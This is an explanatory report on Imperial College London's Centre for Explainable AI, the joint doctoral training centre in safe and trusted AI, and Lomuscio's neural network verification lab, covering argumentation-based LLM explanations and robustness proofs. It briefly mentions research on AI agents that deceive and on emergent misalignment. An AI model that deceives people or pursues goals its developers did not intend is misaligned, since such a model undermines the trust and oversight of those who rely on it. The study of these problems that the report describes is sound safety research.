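# Imperial College London's Centre for Explainable AI and its links to safe and trusted AI research at Imperial

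## What is the Centre for Explainable AI, and how is it tied to other safe-AI work at Imperial?

The Centre for Explainable AI is a research centre at Imperial College London where researchers study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can give people understandable reasons for what they do, a field called explainable AI, or XAI. Francesca Toni, a professor of computational logic, is its founding leader, and Francesco Leofante is Co-Director. Since 2019 Imperial has also been the junior partner of King's College London in a Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) in Safe and Trusted AI, a UK-funded programme that trains PhD students in yearly cohorts. Alessio Lomuscio, who works in the same Department of Computing as Toni, leads a group that proves properties of neural networks. These efforts share people, and for a few years they shared managers, but they are funded separately and are not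 all part of a single programme.

### Explaining, verifying and aligning

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Developers train a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind a chatbot, to predict the next piece of a text, then train it further to follow instructions. Engineers don't choose the weights by hand, and they can't tell from reading them why a network rejected a loan application. Lomuscio described deep networks to Silverman as "huge, deep and inaccessible" in *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*, a 2018–19 feature on Imperial's AI research.

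Explaining a system means giving reasons for its outputs, which can be difficult even when the system isn't a neural network. The statistician Seth Flaxman, then at Imperial, sketched for Silverman a lender's algorithm that plots past borrowers by age and income, finds the nine nearest to a new applicant, and goes with the majority outcome. The rule is easy to follow, but a full explanation would mean showing the applicant the details of nine other people, which would violate their privacy, and the lender may no longer hold the data. With neural networks, there is also a danger that an explanation sounds right but isn't faithful, meaning that it doesn't report what actually produced the output.

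Verification means proving mathematically that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A proof doesn't explain why the network produces a particular output, and it doesn't cover properties that nobody thought to specify.

Alignment is the broader aim of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody can check every action. Explanations may help people notice that a system is pursuing something else, and a proof may rule out one specific kind of failure. A system with both can still be misaligned, for instance if its engineers proved the wrong property.

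### The centre's remit, people and money

Imperial College London says the centre covers explanation methods for various kinds of AI, human-computer interaction, the social sciences, and applications in healthcare, finance and law. Its stated emphasis is on interactive exchanges, including conversations, between people and machines. This emphasis comes from Toni's work on computational argumentation, in which a system sets out the arguments for and against a decision so that a person can dispute them. Toni also leads Imperial's Computational Logic and Argumentation group (CLArg), which helps run the centre's seminar series.

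The centre probably dates from 2020 or 2021. Silverman's feature, last updated in August 2019, surveys explainable AI across Imperial without mentioning it. The first entry in the centre's own list, Imperial College London's *Events*, is a July 2021 workshop on explanation, causality and persuasion. The activity began before the centre had its name. Toni organised a workshop called ExplAIn in April 2018, and the seminars began in March 2019.

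Most members do not specialise in explainable AI. In December 2025 the centre's membership list, *People*, included a surgeon, a reader in medical decision making, an expert on antimicrobial resistance, a professor of the mechanics of materials and a professor who models consumer demand and urban systems. The AI researchers on the list come mostly from the Department of Computing. The list shows who has agreed to be a member, and much of it probably reflects past or possible applications more than daily collaboration.

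The centre's most regular activity is its seminar series. Imperial College London's *Explainable AI Seminars @ Imperial* lists nearly a hundred talks, most attended by 10 to 45 people. For years the talks mainly covered techniques for explaining classifiers. Since late 2025 the programme has moved closer to AI safety. Anna Soligo spoke that November on emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model misbehave much more widely, and Francesco Quinzan gave an overview of AI safety in December. More than 70 people attended Murray Shanahan's talk in March 2026 on whether LLMs can introspect.

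Most of the funding has come through grants to individual researchers. The European Research Council awarded Toni €2.5 million for Argumentation-based Deep Interactive eXplanations (ADIX), a project that ran from October 2021 to September 2026. Brogan wrote in *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible* that most explanation research at the time produced "shallow explanations" that did little to show how an algorithm reached its conclusion. ADIX aimed to let people respond to explanations and to use their responses to refine the system's outputs. The Royal Academy of Engineering and the bank J.P. Morgan funded a research chair for Toni from October 2020 to September 2025. Leofante held an Imperial fellowship worth about £250,000, ending in August 2026, for work on robust explanations of deep neural networks.

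It is only partly clear what has replaced these grants. Imperial College London lists four other projects for the centre, on medical fact-checking, cancer risk algorithms, asthma care and antibiotic resistance, and the last of them ended in April 2025. By December 2026, every grant on the list had passed its end date, and the list showed no new ones. After his fellowship, Leofante became an assistant professor in September 2025, according to REAL Lab, his research group. No successor to Toni's grant or chair has been announced. This is weak evidence that the money has run out, because universities are slow to update such lists and funders often extend projects. But the centre's largest known source of research funding has reached its scheduled end.

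### The doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, announced the CDT in February 2019 as part of a £100 million investment in AI, according to King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019). King's leads the CDT, which has a grant of £6.87 million that runs to 2027. Students spend four years on the programme and register at the university that employs their main supervisor. According to STAI CDT's *PhD programme*, they complete a PhD project, take technical courses and training in ethics and responsible research, and take part in a hackathon and a group project with industrial partners.

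The CDT defines both "safe" and "trusted". A system is safe when its makers can give some assurance that it behaves correctly. The definition of "trusted" has changed. In an early description, King's College London called a system trusted if the average user "can have confidence" in it and its decisions. STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts* now uses "trustworthy" and requires the user's confidence to be "well-placed". This is an improvement because a system could meet the first definition simply by being convincing, whereas the second also requires that users be right to believe it.

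The choice of symbolic AI follows from these definitions. Symbolic AI, which the CDT at first called model-based AI, represents knowledge in explicit symbols and rules that people can inspect and reason about. Researchers can check explicit rules mathematically, which provides the assurance, and can show them to users, which provides grounds for confidence. In a later funding bid, summarised by UKRI (2023), the same partnership added that symbols give people and machines a shared vocabulary, and that data-driven methods such as deep learning "tend to be more difficult to explain" and to analyse for safety.

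This case has two limits. A guarantee about an explicit model applies to the world only as far as the model describes the world correctly. And most of the AI that people now use consists of neural networks, which have no such rules to read. The CDT has not kept strictly to its founding choice. Its students have published on logical rules for training agents, but also on proofs about neural networks and on tests of LLMs that write code. The 2023 bid proposed to teach symbolic methods, data-driven methods and hybrids of the two. Elizabeth Black, who now directs the CDT, told King's College London that its work includes how to align AI behaviour with human values.

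STAI CDT's *People* lists Lomuscio as the CDT's founding Deputy Director and Toni as one of several founding Co-Directors. Neither is in the leadership now. Lomuscio stepped down in April 2023, at the same time as the founding Director, Michael Luck of King's. Black replaced Luck, and Alessandra Russo, a professor of applied computational logic at Imperial, replaced Lomuscio. STAI CDT (2023), which announced the changes, said that Luck and Lomuscio would continue to support the CDT. Imperial still has a formal role in the CDT through Russo and Francesco Belardinelli, who is also at Imperial and sits on the present leadership team, but neither belongs to Toni's centre or Lomuscio's group.

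### The last intake and the successor at King's

The CDT seems to have admitted its last regular cohort in October 2023. Meroño Peñuela (2022), a member of staff at King's, advertised funded places for that date, and the CDT then welcomed a fifth cohort of 20 students from both universities, up from 14 the year before. There were still five cohorts at the annual retreat in July 2024. A student who began a four-year programme in October 2023 would finish in autumn 2027, the year the grant ends.

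Since then the CDT has grown only through "aligned" students, who join its training but are funded elsewhere. STAI CDT's *Apply Now* listed at least four such places, all at King's. Another call was for one student, starting in June 2025.

King's and Imperial tried to renew the partnership in 2023 with a joint bid for a new UKRI centre in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI). Black led the bid, with Alessandra Russo, Belardinelli and Dalal Alrajeh from Imperial and five others from King's. Toni and Lomuscio were not on the team. UKRI invited 32 bidders, including STaR-AI, to submit full proposals. That autumn it funded 12 centres, including Imperial's own centre in digital healthcare, but not STaR-AI.

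King's College London kept the name and now runs a King's Prize Doctoral Programme in STaR-AI, which it presents as "building on the success" of the CDT. The staff come from informatics, digital humanities and the law school at King's. Imperial is not listed as a partner, so STaR-AI succeeds the CDT only at King's, and the joint programme has no joint successor.

### Lomuscio's lab and Imperial-X

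Lomuscio's group, the Safe AI Lab, is older than the CDT and does not depend on it. In 2019 it was called Verification of Autonomous Systems and had a grant from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Since 2018 Lomuscio has held a long-term chair that supports mathematical methods for "the analysis and verification" of AI systems, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Chair in Emerging Technologies 2018*. Lomuscio writes that since 2025 the research has moved on to models that combine images with text and to AI agents.

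The lab's only documented formal tie to the other bodies is with the CDT. In March 2019 the lab announced that it would take part in the CDT alongside other groups at Imperial and King's (Imperial College London, *Safe & Trusted AI CDT*, 2019). It has no such tie to the Centre for Explainable AI, whose membership list does not include Lomuscio.

Imperial-X (I-X), the university's cross-disciplinary AI initiative, does not strongly connect the two either. Imperial College London's *Alessio Lomuscio* lists Lomuscio's office in the I-X building at White City in west London, while Toni and Leofante work in the Huxley Building in South Kensington. I-X's *Contact Us* counts 100 academics in more than 30 research initiatives, including one on neutrinos, so an address there is evidence of little more than an interest in AI.

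### How much the groups publish together

Joint papers are better evidence of contact than membership lists. The STAI CDT's *Publications* list had about 190 entries by August 2026, each with at least one CDT student as an author. Toni is an author of 15 and Lomuscio of 12, but they have no paper in common on the list.

| Person | Centre for Explainable AI | CDT | Entries on the CDT's list |
|---|---|---|---|
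| Francesca Toni | Founding leader | Founding Co-Director, since departed | 15 |
| Alessio Lomuscio | Not on the member list | Founding Deputy Director until April 2023 | 12 |
| Francesco Leofante | Co-Director | No leadership role | 2, both with Lomuscio |
| Francesco Belardinelli | Not on the member list | Leadership team | 14, of which 4 with Toni |
| Alessandra Russo | Not on the member list | Deputy Director since April 2023 | 4 |
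| Antonio Rago | Honorary Lecturer | No leadership role | 4, all with Toni |

The totals depend on very few students, and would be quite different if one or two of them had chosen another supervisor. Avinash Kori co-wrote seven of Toni's 15 papers, Francis Rhys Ward four, Fabrizio Russo (no longer a student, and not to be confused with Alessandra Russo) three and Gabriel Freedman one. Patrick Henriksen, the CDT's first graduate, co-wrote seven of Lomuscio's 12.

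All four papers that Toni and Belardinelli wrote together come from Ward's research on deception and goals in AI agents. This suggests that the centre's closest link with the CDT's present leadership is one student's work on alignment. The link between explanation and verification is even weaker. It consists of two 2022 papers, neither of them about explanation, that Leofante wrote with Henriksen and Lomuscio. One is on repairing a network's mistakes, and the other is on designing networks that are easier to verify.

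The list covers only work by CDT students, so a paper that Toni and Lomuscio wrote together without a CDT student would not appear. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a paper on AI deception by Ward with Toni and Belardinelli among the co-authors, should be on the list but is missing. Blog posts and short workshop papers count the same as major conference papers, and one title appears twice. The figures also don't cover seminars, shared courses, informal advice or one group's use of another's methods. They support only the narrow conclusion that the CDT gave Toni's and Lomuscio's students a common training without producing a recorded joint paper by their supervisors.

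People have moved between the institutions more than projects have. Freedman and Fabrizio Russo, both from the CDT, help to organise the centre's seminars, and Russo is now a research associate there. Antonio Rago and Oana Cocarascu were PhD students in Toni's group when Silverman visited, working on a film recommender that users could argue with. Cocarascu has since co-written nine entries on the CDT's list, mostly with students and staff at King's. Rago now works at King's too and keeps an honorary lectureship at Imperial. The list includes four papers he co-wrote with Toni. Two of them appeared in 2025, one on explaining image classifiers and one on letting people contest an LLM's verdict on a claim.

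## How does the centre explain an AI decision so that people can challenge it?

The centre's main method is computational argumentation, a form of symbolic AI. A program records which arguments attack or support which others, then uses a fixed rule to work out how well supported a conclusion is. The theory is more than thirty years old, but for most of that time people had to prepare the arguments and rules by hand. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) argues that LLMs remove this need because they can produce arguments from ordinary text. Toni's group has built two systems that use LLMs in this way, partly with money from the ADIX grant.

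### What people need in order to object

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that lends only to people in continuous employment, and whose rules exclude anyone who has taken a career break. An applicant who took parental leave could object to the refusal, or to the step that treated the leave as a gap in employment. A regulator could object to the rule itself, whoever the applicant is. People can dispute a refusal without an explanation, but they need to see the rule before they can dispute it.

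Many explanation methods only name the inputs that mattered most, such as "career breaks". Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for a different decision, assume that the original decision was correct. Leofante and colleagues want explanations that show the system's reasoning, and they want the system to be able to revise its decision when an objection succeeds. EU data protection law already gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but that right is of little use if nobody can correct the system.

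### How a debate gets a score

The group usually represents a debate as a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). A QBAF consists of a set of arguments, a record of which arguments attack or support which others, and a starting score between 0 and 1 for each argument. In the group's LLM systems, the arguments form a tree with the claim at the root.

A rule called DF-QuAD turns starting scores into final strengths, beginning with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports. For any other argument, it first combines the strengths v₁, v₂, … of the attackers into a single attack value:

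a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

With no attackers, a is 0. Two attackers of strength 0.5 give 0.75, so extra attackers add less and less. The supporters combine in the same way into a support value, s. An argument with starting score b then has this final strength:

- b + (1 − b)(s − a), if support is stronger
- b − b(a − s), if attack is stronger
- b, if they are equal

In a loan decision, the claim that an applicant will repay might start at a strength of 0.5. A steady income supports the claim at 0.8. A recent career break attacks it at 0.6, but the break was parental leave, which attacks that objection at 0.5 and reduces it to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75, and a lender who approves anything above 0.5 approves the loan. If a loan officer then learns that the income came from a contract that has ended, and cuts the strength of that support to 0.1,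 the attack becomes stronger than the support. The claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4, and the lender rejects the loan.

The claim's starting score strongly affects the verdict. At 0.5, the verdict depends only on whether support or attack is stronger. At 0.8, attack has to exceed support by at least 0.375 to overturn the claim.

### Argumentative LLMs

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, applied this to checking whether claims are true. Their paper, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, introduced Argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs, which work in three steps:

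1. The LLM writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or returns nothing if it finds no convincing argument. In a deeper version it then does the same for each of those arguments.
2. A separate prompt asks the LLM how confident it is that each argument is valid and compelling. The answers become the starting scores. The claim itself starts either at 0.5 or at the LLM's own estimate.
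3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

Freedman and colleagues tested seven LLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim tests strategic reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. The researchers compared ArgLLMs with asking the LLM directly, asking for its confidence in the claim, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the LLM writes out its reasoning before it answers. They also ran a larger model, GPT-4o, on MedClaim. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for OpenAI's two GPT-4o models, with ArgLLMs using one supporter and one attacker.

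| Test | Direct question | Stated confidence | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | ArgLLM, LLM scores the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

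Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs are about as accurate as chain-of-thought prompting and give better explanations. The conclusion about accuracy is fair for the version in which the LLM sets the claim's starting score. But when that version uses one supporting and one attacking argument, its accuracy is within 0.04 of that from simply asking the LLM for its confidence, for every model and dataset. When the claim starts at 0.5 and only the arguments count, accuracy usually drops. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the LLM's starting score, and the graph contains no reasons for that score.

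The verdict also depends on the scores given to the arguments. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared asking the LLM for scores with three more elaborate methods, most of which sample several answers and measure how well they agree. Asking the LLM was best, or statistically tied for best, in all 36 set-ups. In one, it gave an accuracy of 0.656, while the next best method gave 0.526, barely better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues used small models and ran each experiment only once, but the results suggest that poor scores can make verdicts much less accurate.

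Users can change the scores. In one example, an ArgLLM wrongly rejected a claim because it had scored a fallacious attacking argument at 0.9. Cutting that score to 0.5 corrected the verdict. Freedman and colleagues also proved that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side, or adding a new one, can't lower the claim's final strength. Arguments on the claim's side include those that attack its attackers. A change may still have no effect, because once one supporter has strength 1, other supporters can't raise the claim's strength further. The guarantee also holds when users are mistaken or simply want a different answer.

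In *ArgLLM-App*, Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) put the method on a public website, where users can move sliders to change scores, add their own arguments and upload documents for the LLM to use. They limited the graphs to two layers of arguments below the claim to avoid overloading people. That limit may not be enough, because a two-layer graph with the maximum of four supporters and four attackers per argument has 73 boxes.

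### ArgEval and corrections that carry over

ArgLLMs are locally contestable, meaning that a correction fixes only one case and the same bad argument may turn up in the next. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) call a system globally contestable if an objection to one case can change the reasoning it uses across cases, so that it also does better on others. Their system, ArgEval, builds its argument graphs before it sees any cases.

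The researchers tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. An LLM listed the treatments in four clinical guidelines, and the researchers kept nine. For each treatment, an LLM wrote general arguments for and against, scored them, and attached conditions specifying which patients each argument applies to. When a patient's description arrives, the LLM only has to extract facts such as age and tumour location. Ordinary code then removes the arguments that don't apply, and DF-QuAD scores each treatment on the rest.

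The test used 360 invented patients, covering every combination of four ages, five levels of general health, three tumour locations, three results of a tumour test and two sexes. A set of rules, reviewed by an oncologist, labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, giving 3,240 labels. The match rate is the share of ArgEval's scores that fall in the band for their label. This measure is lenient because the bands overlap. For example, a score of 0.4 counts as correct for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended".

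| LLM | Method | Best match rate | Text generated, in millions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | LLM alone | 0.878 | 6.59 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Adapted ArgLLMs | 0.868 | 19.89 |
| gpt-oss-20b | ArgEval | 0.849 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3-30B | LLM alone | 0.863 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3-30B | Adapted ArgLLMs | 0.862 | 21.73 |
| Qwen3-30B | ArgEval | 0.882 | 1.38 |

Even the version of ArgEval that generated the most tokens (words or parts of words) produced less than half as many as the shortest run of an LLM alone. These figures leave out the initial listing of treatments, which all the methods shared. The accuracy result is weaker because the table shows the best of eight versions of ArgEval for each LLM. The worst version had a match rate of only 0.443, so a hospital would need to know in advance which version to use.

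For the case study, Dejl and colleagues chose a middling version, with a match rate of 0.801, and looked at one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. ArgEval had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy, both unsuitable, above a suitable drug. The researchers adjusted the scores of the arguments about the high dose until the option's total fell just below 0.5. They also reworded the descriptions of two facts that the LLM had to extract when considering surgery. The match rate across all patients rose to 0.878, or about 250 more correct labels.

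This shows that one correction can help other cases, but the size of the gain is partly due to the test's design. A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, so a mistake about that location affected many of them. The researchers also chose the corrections themselves, with an oncology specialist on the team, and a bad correction would spread to other patients just as easily.

### Are the explanations faithful by construction?

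Dejl and colleagues say that explanations drawn from QBAFs are "faithful by construction". They argue that a fixed calculation, which anyone can repeat, produces the verdict from the graph, rather than the LLM deciding first and producing the graph afterwards. The graph therefore explains the verdict much as a decision tree's rules explain its output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation requires making the decision separately from generating the explanation. LLMs that explain their own answers don't do this, whereas in ArgLLMs and ArgEval a formula makes the final decision.

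However, an LLM still writes the arguments and chooses the scores, and nobody can see why it gave one argument 0.8 and another 0.3. It might be biased towards one answer and write weaker arguments for the other side. The graph would then show the calculation accurately, but not the bias that decided the result. ArgEval's mistake about surgery also had a cause outside the graph. The general graph contained the right reasons not to operate, but the LLM failed to extract the fact that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, so the code removed them. A doctor reading the patient's final graph would have seen an accurate calculation that left out the decisive argument.

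Vasileiou and colleagues argue for this division of labour, in which the LLM proposes arguments, a formal program evaluates them, and users can edit the graph and see the result change. They also want every argument to link to its source text, so that people can catch unsupported claims. This approach works well for checking a decision, because a doctor can judge whether an argument is sound without knowing why an LLM wrote it. But it is poorly suited to finding out what the LLM is doing, which is often what matters for alignment. The phrase "faithful by construction" is accurate for the step from graph to verdict but misleading if people take it to cover the whole system.

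*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more demanding standard: an explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. ArgLLMs would probably do badly by this standard, because the LLM writes new arguments and scores for each claim. ArgEval should do better because its general graphs stay fixed. A doctor could work out how ArgEval's advice would change if the same patient were 50 instead of 75, as long as the LLM extracts the facts correctly.

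### Do people make better decisions with these systems?

There is no direct evidence yet that these explanations help people challenge decisions. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations, and Dejl and colleagues left user studies of ArgEval to future work. The closest result comes from a 2025 pilot on legal questions. According to Imperial College London, legal experts reviewed 20 ArgLLM explanations and found the arguments on the correct side sound and true to the legal context in 17. That is encouraging about the quality of the arguments, but the experts weren't using them to make decisions. In another study from Toni's group, removing forecasts that conflicted with the forecaster's own arguments improved accuracy. However, users' judgements didn't generally follow the group's definition of such a conflict, so people may not weigh arguments according to the group's formulas.

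Studies from elsewhere give mixed results. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave 204 people reasoning problems along with an LLM's reasoning, shown either as text or as a map of supporting and opposing arguments. On hard verbal problems, people with the map followed the LLM's wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often. On visual puzzles, the map made people worse at telling when to trust the AI. In both cases, people were more satisfied with the format that helped them less, so asking users which explanation they like is a bad way to choose one. The maps had no scores, and participants could expand but not edit them.

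Well-written arguments can also mislead people. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict things like whether a student would pass a course. Adding an LLM's written explanation to its prediction made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but didn't make them more accurate. ArgLLMs present both sides, which might reduce this effect, but the LLM's scores could also make a weak argument look authoritative.

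Editable graphs have had even less testing. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an LLM suggests changes to an argument graph and a person decides whether to accept them, but their expert study included only four professionals. Even if such tools reduce errors, checking and correcting the arguments may take longer than doing the work without the system, a possibility that Vasileiou and colleagues list as an open question.

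## What can Lomuscio's group prove about a neural network, and how does proof help explanation?

Lomuscio's group can prove that an image classifier with about 20 million weights gives the same answer under every change of a given kind, if the change is small or simple enough. The group most often proves local robustness, meaning that a network's decision stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of a given one. Researchers at the Centre for Explainable AI have used similar mathematics on explanations, to prove that advice to a rejected loan applicant will still hold after the lender updates its model.

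### Local robustness

Classifiers can be fragile. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a dashboard photo in which turning one pixel green changes a network's answer from red traffic light to green. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Testing can find them but can't rule them out.

A proof needs an exact statement of the property. Suppose a network correctly puts an input x in class y. It is locally robust within a distance ε if

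f_y(x′) > f_i(x′) for every other class i, and for every x′ with |x′ₖ − xₖ| ≤ ε for all k.

Here f_i is the network's score for class i, and xₖ is a single input number, such as the brightness of one pixel. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a verifier sound if every property it certifies holds, and complete if it never returns "unknown". Complete verifiers can take a very long time, so much of the research aims to get an answer sooner.

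### How a proof works

Most networks the group verifies are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs the larger of its input and zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Without the kink at zero, the whole network would be one linear formula and easy to verify.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, where d = x₁ − x₂ and the score is ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.5). A positive score means "yes". At x = (1, 0.5), d is 0.5 and so is the score. Bound propagation works out the range of each quantity in turn, from the inputs to the score:

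| Quantity | Each input moves by up to 0.1 | Each input moves by up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| ReLU(d) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| ReLU(d − 0.5) | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Lower bound on the score | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| True minimum of the score | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At 0.1 the bound is positive, which proves that the answer stays "yes". At 0.2 the answer also stays "yes", but the bound is too loose to prove it. The bound is loose because it combines two values that cannot occur together: the lowest value of ReLU(d), at d = 0.1, and the highest value of ReLU(d − 0.5), at d = 0.9.

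Splitting the problem at d = 0.5 fixes this. If d is between 0.1 and 0.5, then ReLU(d − 0.5) is 0, so the score is d, which is at least 0.1. If d is between 0.5 and 0.9, the score is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The score is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

A verifier can also avoid the split here by using symbolic interval propagation, which carries formulas forward instead of plain ranges. Since d is always positive, ReLU(d) equals d. Between d = 0.1 and d = 0.9, ReLU(d − 0.5) never rises above the straight line 0.5d − 0.05. The score is therefore at least d − (0.5d − 0.05) = 0.5d + 0.05, which is never below 0.1. This bound is the exact minimum in this example, but in a deep network the gaps between the ReLUs and their straight lines add up, and the verifier may still have to split.

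The other approach is to describe the network exactly as a mixed-integer programme, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input z and output y, the programme adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

- y ≥ z and y ≥ 0
- y ≤ z + Mδ
- y ≤ M(1 − δ)

These constraints force y = z if δ is 0 and y = 0 if δ is 1. A solver then looks for an allowed input with a score of zero or less. In the example, the second unit's δ indicates which side of d = 0.5 the input is on. Neither value of δ permits such a score, so the solver reports that no solution exists, and this result is the proof. If a solution did exist, it would be an adversarial example. The search is difficult because n undecided ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones, although good solvers can rule out many at once.

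### From a pole on a cart to image classifiers

This encoding comes from *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017). Hardly any methods for proving things about neural networks existed at the time, though another team was independently building a verifier called Reluplex. Lomuscio and Maganti trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units to balance a pole on a moving cart, then checked whether it could break any of four rules about which way to push. The solver proved that the network obeyed three of the rules and took under a second to find a violation of the fourth. In that case, the cart was near the left end of its track and still moving left, but the network didn't favour a push to the right by the required margin.

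The method also worked on a text classifier with 512 hidden units, taking about 40 seconds, but only when 950 of its 1,000 inputs were fixed. Solving times were already hard to predict, with two questions about the same 232-unit network taking 3 and 47 seconds.

The group's papers at the 2025 AAAI conference include *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025), which makes symbolic bounds faster to compute. Back-substitution writes the bounds for each layer in terms of the layer before, and keeps substituting until only the inputs are left. This gives tight bounds but is slow. During substitution, the new method checks whether bounds that take less computation already show that a ReLU is always on or always off. If so, it drops that unit from the remaining work. The final bounds are exactly as tight as before.

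The networks had between 92,000 and 21.8 million weights, and the baseline was ordinary back-substitution. The table gives results from a single pass, without splitting, for the two largest networks, both standard image classifiers.

| Network | Largest brightness change | Proofs, out of 50 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 11.7 million weights | 0.0001 | 39 | 38% |
| ResNet18 | 0.001 | 14 | 16% |
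| ResNet18 | 0.01 | 0 | 2% |
| ResNet34, 21.8 million weights | 0.0001 | 50 | 24% |
| ResNet34 | 0.001 | 0 | 5% |
| ResNet34 | 0.01 | 0 | 1% |

The method saves the most time where proofs were already possible, and does little to make more proofs possible. The pixel changes are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. When a proof is missing, the bounds were too loose to settle the question, and the network may still be robust. Splitting helps. When Kouvaros and colleagues added their method to Venus, the group's complete verifier, it proved 34 of the 50 ResNet18 cases at 0.001 instead of 14, but at 0.01 it ran out of time on all 50.

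*Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) covers blur, camera shake and sharpening. Software produces these effects with a kernel, a small grid of weights that replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. The researchers made the weights depend on a number, z, which runs from 0 for the original image to 1 for the full effect. For diagonal camera shake on a 3 × 3 grid, the centre weight is 1 − 2z/3 and two opposite corners each get z/3. Every pixel is then a linear function of z, so an extra layer at the front of the network can turn z into the blurred image. The verifier searches over one number instead of thousands of pixels, and it can split the range of z whenever the bounds are too loose.

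They tested a ResNet18 on 50 small images that it classified correctly. The table shows how many of these the network provably classifies correctly at every dial setting up to the maximum.

| Effect | 3 × 3 grid, maximum 1 | 9 × 9 grid, maximum 0.2 | 9 × 9 grid, maximum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 32 | 46 | 10 |
| Sharpening | 46 | 46 | 40 |
| Camera shake at 0° | 42 | 45 | 19 |
| Camera shake at 45° | 40 | 46 | 17 |

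For every other image, the verifier found a setting that made the network fail, so no result was inconclusive. The baseline, a 2022 method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, lets each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values nearby. This covers a much wider range of effects, but it yielded no proofs for any of the networks.

Both papers tested a ResNet18 with 11.7 million weights, but one reached a verdict on every image under heavy blur, while the other proved nothing at a brightness change of 0.01. The number of weights is evidently a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. Smaller images and splitting the dial probably explain much of the difference.

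The blur proofs also cover only the listed kernels, one at a time. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, proposes a verifier for combined distortion and noise, which can occur together in real images. In one of its set-ups, the share of images with a robustness proof fell from 56.3% under a fixed blur pattern to 16.7% under the combined changes.

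### Safe Intelligence, and models that see, read and act

Lomuscio launched a company, Safe Intelligence, in 2021 to sell this kind of verification, and is its chief technology officer. The company raised £4.15 million in seed funding, according to Silverman's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, and has worked on lending models and on systems for autonomous cargo aircraft. Silverman writes that the platform can efficiently test a model against whole libraries of changes, such as every change in lighting that a sunset could create.

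The article gives no model sizes, but the paper by Kouvaros and colleagues is a fair check on its claims, since all four authors list Safe Intelligence as an affiliation. The paper supports the claim that one proof can cover a continuous range of lighting, which no finite set of tests can do. It doesn't support the sunset example for large image models, because a sunset changes an image's brightness by far more than 0.001, the level at which the method proved nothing for ResNet34. Smaller models are more promising, and a lending model with a few dozen inputs is much easier to verify than a model that takes camera images. Safe Intelligence may also have better unpublished methods.

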